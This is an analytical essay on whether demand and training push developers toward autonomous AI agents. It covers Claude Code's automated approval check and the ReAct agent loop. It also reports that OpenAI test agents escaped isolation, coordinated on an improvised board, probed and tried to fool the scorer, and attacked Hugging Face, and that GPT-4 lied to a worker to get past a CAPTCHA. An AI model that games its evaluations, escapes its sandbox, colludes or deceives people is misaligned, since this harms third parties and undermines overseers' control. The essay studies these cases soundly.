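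In August 2026, Anthropic stopped using step-by-step approval as the default for individual and team subscribers. An automated check now reviews each action and blocks any that look destructive. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that approvals interrupted long tasks and had become a poor safeguard, since users agreed to 97% of requests. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, one request in each session was for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it, falling to about 5% among those who had already answered 50 or more requests. The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

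The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than ordinary users. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, agrees that the automated check is better than constant approvals, but notes that it still lets through 11% of the dangerous commands.

This supports the claim that demand leads designers to give their systems more independence. Many users were bypassing the approvals before Anthropic changed the default, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks turned off. However, Anthropic always intended Claude Code to act, so this case doesn't show that demand can make designers build agents they didn't intend to build. Users also kept some control in other ways. They rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented, compared with 3% of individual actions, and experienced users interrupted it more often than new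 ones.

Programmers have taken up agents quickly. Later research by Anthropic found that the share of projects with coding-agent activity on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, had more than doubled since late 2025. Claude Code users spent an average of 20 hours a week with it. In early 2026, software engineering accounted for nearly half the actions that agents took through Anthropic's service for outside developers, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. A person appeared to be involved in some way in about 73% of the actions.

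The market evidence for agents is strongest in programming, where users can test the results and undo many mistakes. There is no comparable evidence from a company that tried to compete with tools alone. LawZero depends on donors and governments, so its survival would not show that a predictor without goals can attract customers.

### How chat models became agents

A language model that only produces text can act with the help of a short program, which works as follows:

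1. The program gives the model a goal and a description of some tools, such as a search engine.
2. The model writes a request to use one of them.
3. The program carries out the request and adds the result to the text.
4. The model continues from there, and the cycle repeats until it writes that it has finished.

The model still predicts text, but the combined system chooses each action based on the results of earlier ones. In *ReAct* (2022), Shunyu Yao and colleagues built a loop of this kind around a model that had only been pretrained. On two tests of acting in simulated environments, it beat systems trained by imitation or reinforcement learning, with one or two worked examples in its prompt. In 2023, programmers outside OpenAI put GPT-4 into similar loops. The best known was Auto-GPT, which took a goal from the user and wrote its own list of steps, although it often got stuck.

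A predictor can do this because its training text describes so many people pursuing goals. Gwern had considered tools behaving like agents a mostly theoretical concern until GPT-3 proved good at imitating agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?* quotes OpenAI's technical report on a test in which GPT-4 needed a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. To get the help, GPT-4 falsely told the worker that it was not a robot and had a vision impairment.

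There is therefore good evidence that users can turn a predictor into an agent. If they can download the model, its developer can do little to stop them. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can refuse service, but may not know what its customers have built. Anthropic, for example, sees the individual actions that customers' agents request, but it cannot reliably link separate requests into one session and may not see all the human review that takes place.

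Developers then began to train models for this use. Practice with search engines and other software, as in the later training of *K2-Horizon*, makes a model more reliable on tasks with many steps. OpenAI also trains its leading models to divide work among several copies that exchange messages. Because developers built these later agents deliberately, the agents support the claim about designers' choices more than the claim about users.

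### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking abilities with ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a particular software flaw. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

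These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They relied heavily on AI to analyse about 1,300 very long records of the agents' actions and reasoning.

Many of the agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible. The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct answers without exploiting the flaw, but they believed that the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of the agents' efforts to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it.

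METR had an AI system label the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment. An agent could have several reasons. The investigators did not have time to check the labels in detail.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared computing resources or login details | 66 |
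| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60% of the agents appeared to be seeking mainly information about the scorer, and about 30% solutions or records. OpenAI's technical report on the incident emphasizes solutions. The two accounts may differ less than they seem to, because most agents mentioned both motives and METR found them hard to separate. Either kind of information could help an agent pass the test.

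No model has ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and according to OpenAI, these made up 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. This is evidence against a general drive to gather information, which should have led agents with solvable tasks to join in too. Part of the difference may arise because an agent that solves its task can stop early and is less likely to find the board. One leading agent also seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face when others found no link to the software it was trying to break into, although its record ends soon afterwards.

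Some of the agents' behaviour went beyond their own tasks. Many had no clear idea how the attack would help and hoped to find something interesting to share. Others ran experiments that were likely to make their own task fail, so that the rest could learn about the scorer, which could help them pass the same test. Some of these agents thought they had already lost their own chance of passing. The most likely explanation is that the agents wanted information because it might help some agent's score, not because they had a separate drive to collect it. Researchers could test this by giving agents the same opportunity to explore after they had solved their tasks.

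Nobody had asked for the attack, and many agents recognised that it was outside their task. One gave "task impossible, peers doing it" as its reasons for continuing. METR did not investigate how training had contributed, so the evidence on that comes from OpenAI. During one of the training runs behind the main model, agents increasingly probed systems outside their tasks and were sometimes rewarded for it. In one exercise, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the website had no setting for it. The agent explored its surroundings, gained full control of the computer and changed the time, and the training procedure rewarded the result. OpenAI also thinks that training agents to cooperate through an official tool led them to improvise their own channels.

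This is strong evidence that training can produce information-seeking that nobody requested. But OpenAI had deliberately trained these models to act and valued their persistence on hard problems, so it is not evidence that training turned a tool into an agent. The models became a broader kind of agent than their designers wanted.

The designers' choices still mattered. The model mainly responsible was an internal prototype. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI found that the software and instructions it uses in its products could make such break-ins more than 100 times less likely. It had left these and other safeguards out of the evaluation to measure what the models could do.

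Other companies besides OpenAI have this problem. According to the news site The Decoder, Anthropic has reported agents that escaped their test environments to cheat, and METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. METR wants investigators to establish which motives drove the worst cases and how training produced them. Without those findings, it is hard to tell whether competition makes such behaviour likely or whether developers could prevent it with better-designed tasks.

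### Costs, law and self-imposed limits

Companies also have reasons to hold back. In the programming example, removing step-by-step approval saves a person 50 minutes per task, which is worth $50 if their time costs $60 an hour. If an accident costs $1 million, removing approval is worthwhile only if it adds less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of an accident to each task. For a chemical plant where an accident costs $100 million, the added chance must be less than 1 in 2 million, and the company might need years of records to show that its system is that safe.

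This restrains a company only if it pays for the accident. When other people bear the cost, competition favours the firm that ignores it, and liability law is one way to make that firm pay. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, arguing that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleging it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). If such cases succeed, developers will have more reason to limit what agents can do, including during tests.

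But liability does not always give companies a reason to keep human approval. If people miss 86% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did, a company could reduce its accidents by replacing them with an automated check that misses fewer. It could also ask people to approve fewer things and give them time to think about each one. Users reject Claude Code's plans at a high rate, which suggests that they consider some decisions carefully.

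If a simulator is accurate enough, a system can make dangerous or expensive mistakes there instead of in the real world. This reduces the harm from exploration but not the pressure to build agents, since it removes one obstacle to training them. Simulators also have to be secure. OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated test environment and attacked a real company.

Laws that require human approval for particular actions could weaken the competitive pressure, because a company that complies does not fall behind rivals bound by the same law. Companies in other countries might still gain an advantage. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to remain. One of Gwern's examples is the US military, which promised to keep people in control of armed drones but struggled to find enough pilots and moved towards more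 autonomy.

Developers can also limit their own systems. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, called it a constitution of sorts for future models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the code puts human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft, a model must accept being shut down, and must fail a task if it can only complete it by breaking the rules. OpenAI's agents broke the rules when they faced impossible tasks.

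Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but Revell (2026) says in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that it should guide development in 2027 and beyond. The company also sells an agentic programming model, so it is still building agents while limiting how they behave. This commitment would be good evidence against the premise if Microsoft kept to it after a less restricted rival began to win its customers.

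### Agents as products and learners that choose their training

Anthropic defines an agent as an AI system with tools for taking actions, such as running code or sending messages. An agent in this sense need not choose any of its training data. A model can learn entirely from text and another model's answers and then act for customers in a loop like the one in *ReAct*. Like Lampinen's network, it makes choices while it works, but the developer decides which records, if any, to use in later training.

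Conversely, a model that practises on problems it wrote itself, like the one in *Absolute Zero*, could afterwards do nothing but answer questions. Customers who pay for an agent want finished work, and most have no reason to care who chose its training data. Sales of agents are therefore evidence of pressure to build systems that act, but not of pressure to build learners that direct their own training.

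That pressure would come from developers' costs, because engineers who write tasks and select data can become a bottleneck, as Khurram Javed argued. *Aren't AIs just tools?* cites two OpenAI researchers who reported in July 2025 that they had used their latest agent to train a better version of itself. The leading models were also good at choosing experiments in *TasteVal*, which gives developers another reason to let models make such choices. But a developer could give this work to a separate program or an earlier model, and the model in training would still be a passive learner.

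The Hugging Face incident also shows how agents can affect their own training without choosing to. During part of the training of OpenAI's internal model, agents already had an unauthorised message board and a way onto the internet. Their successful shortcuts became training data, and the training procedure made similar behaviour more likely. The data came from the model's own policy and the scoring was seriously flawed, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the agents explored in order to learn from it. To show that competition favours learners that choose their own experiences, developers would have to find that such a learner outperforms one trained, at the same cost, on data selected by engineers or another model.
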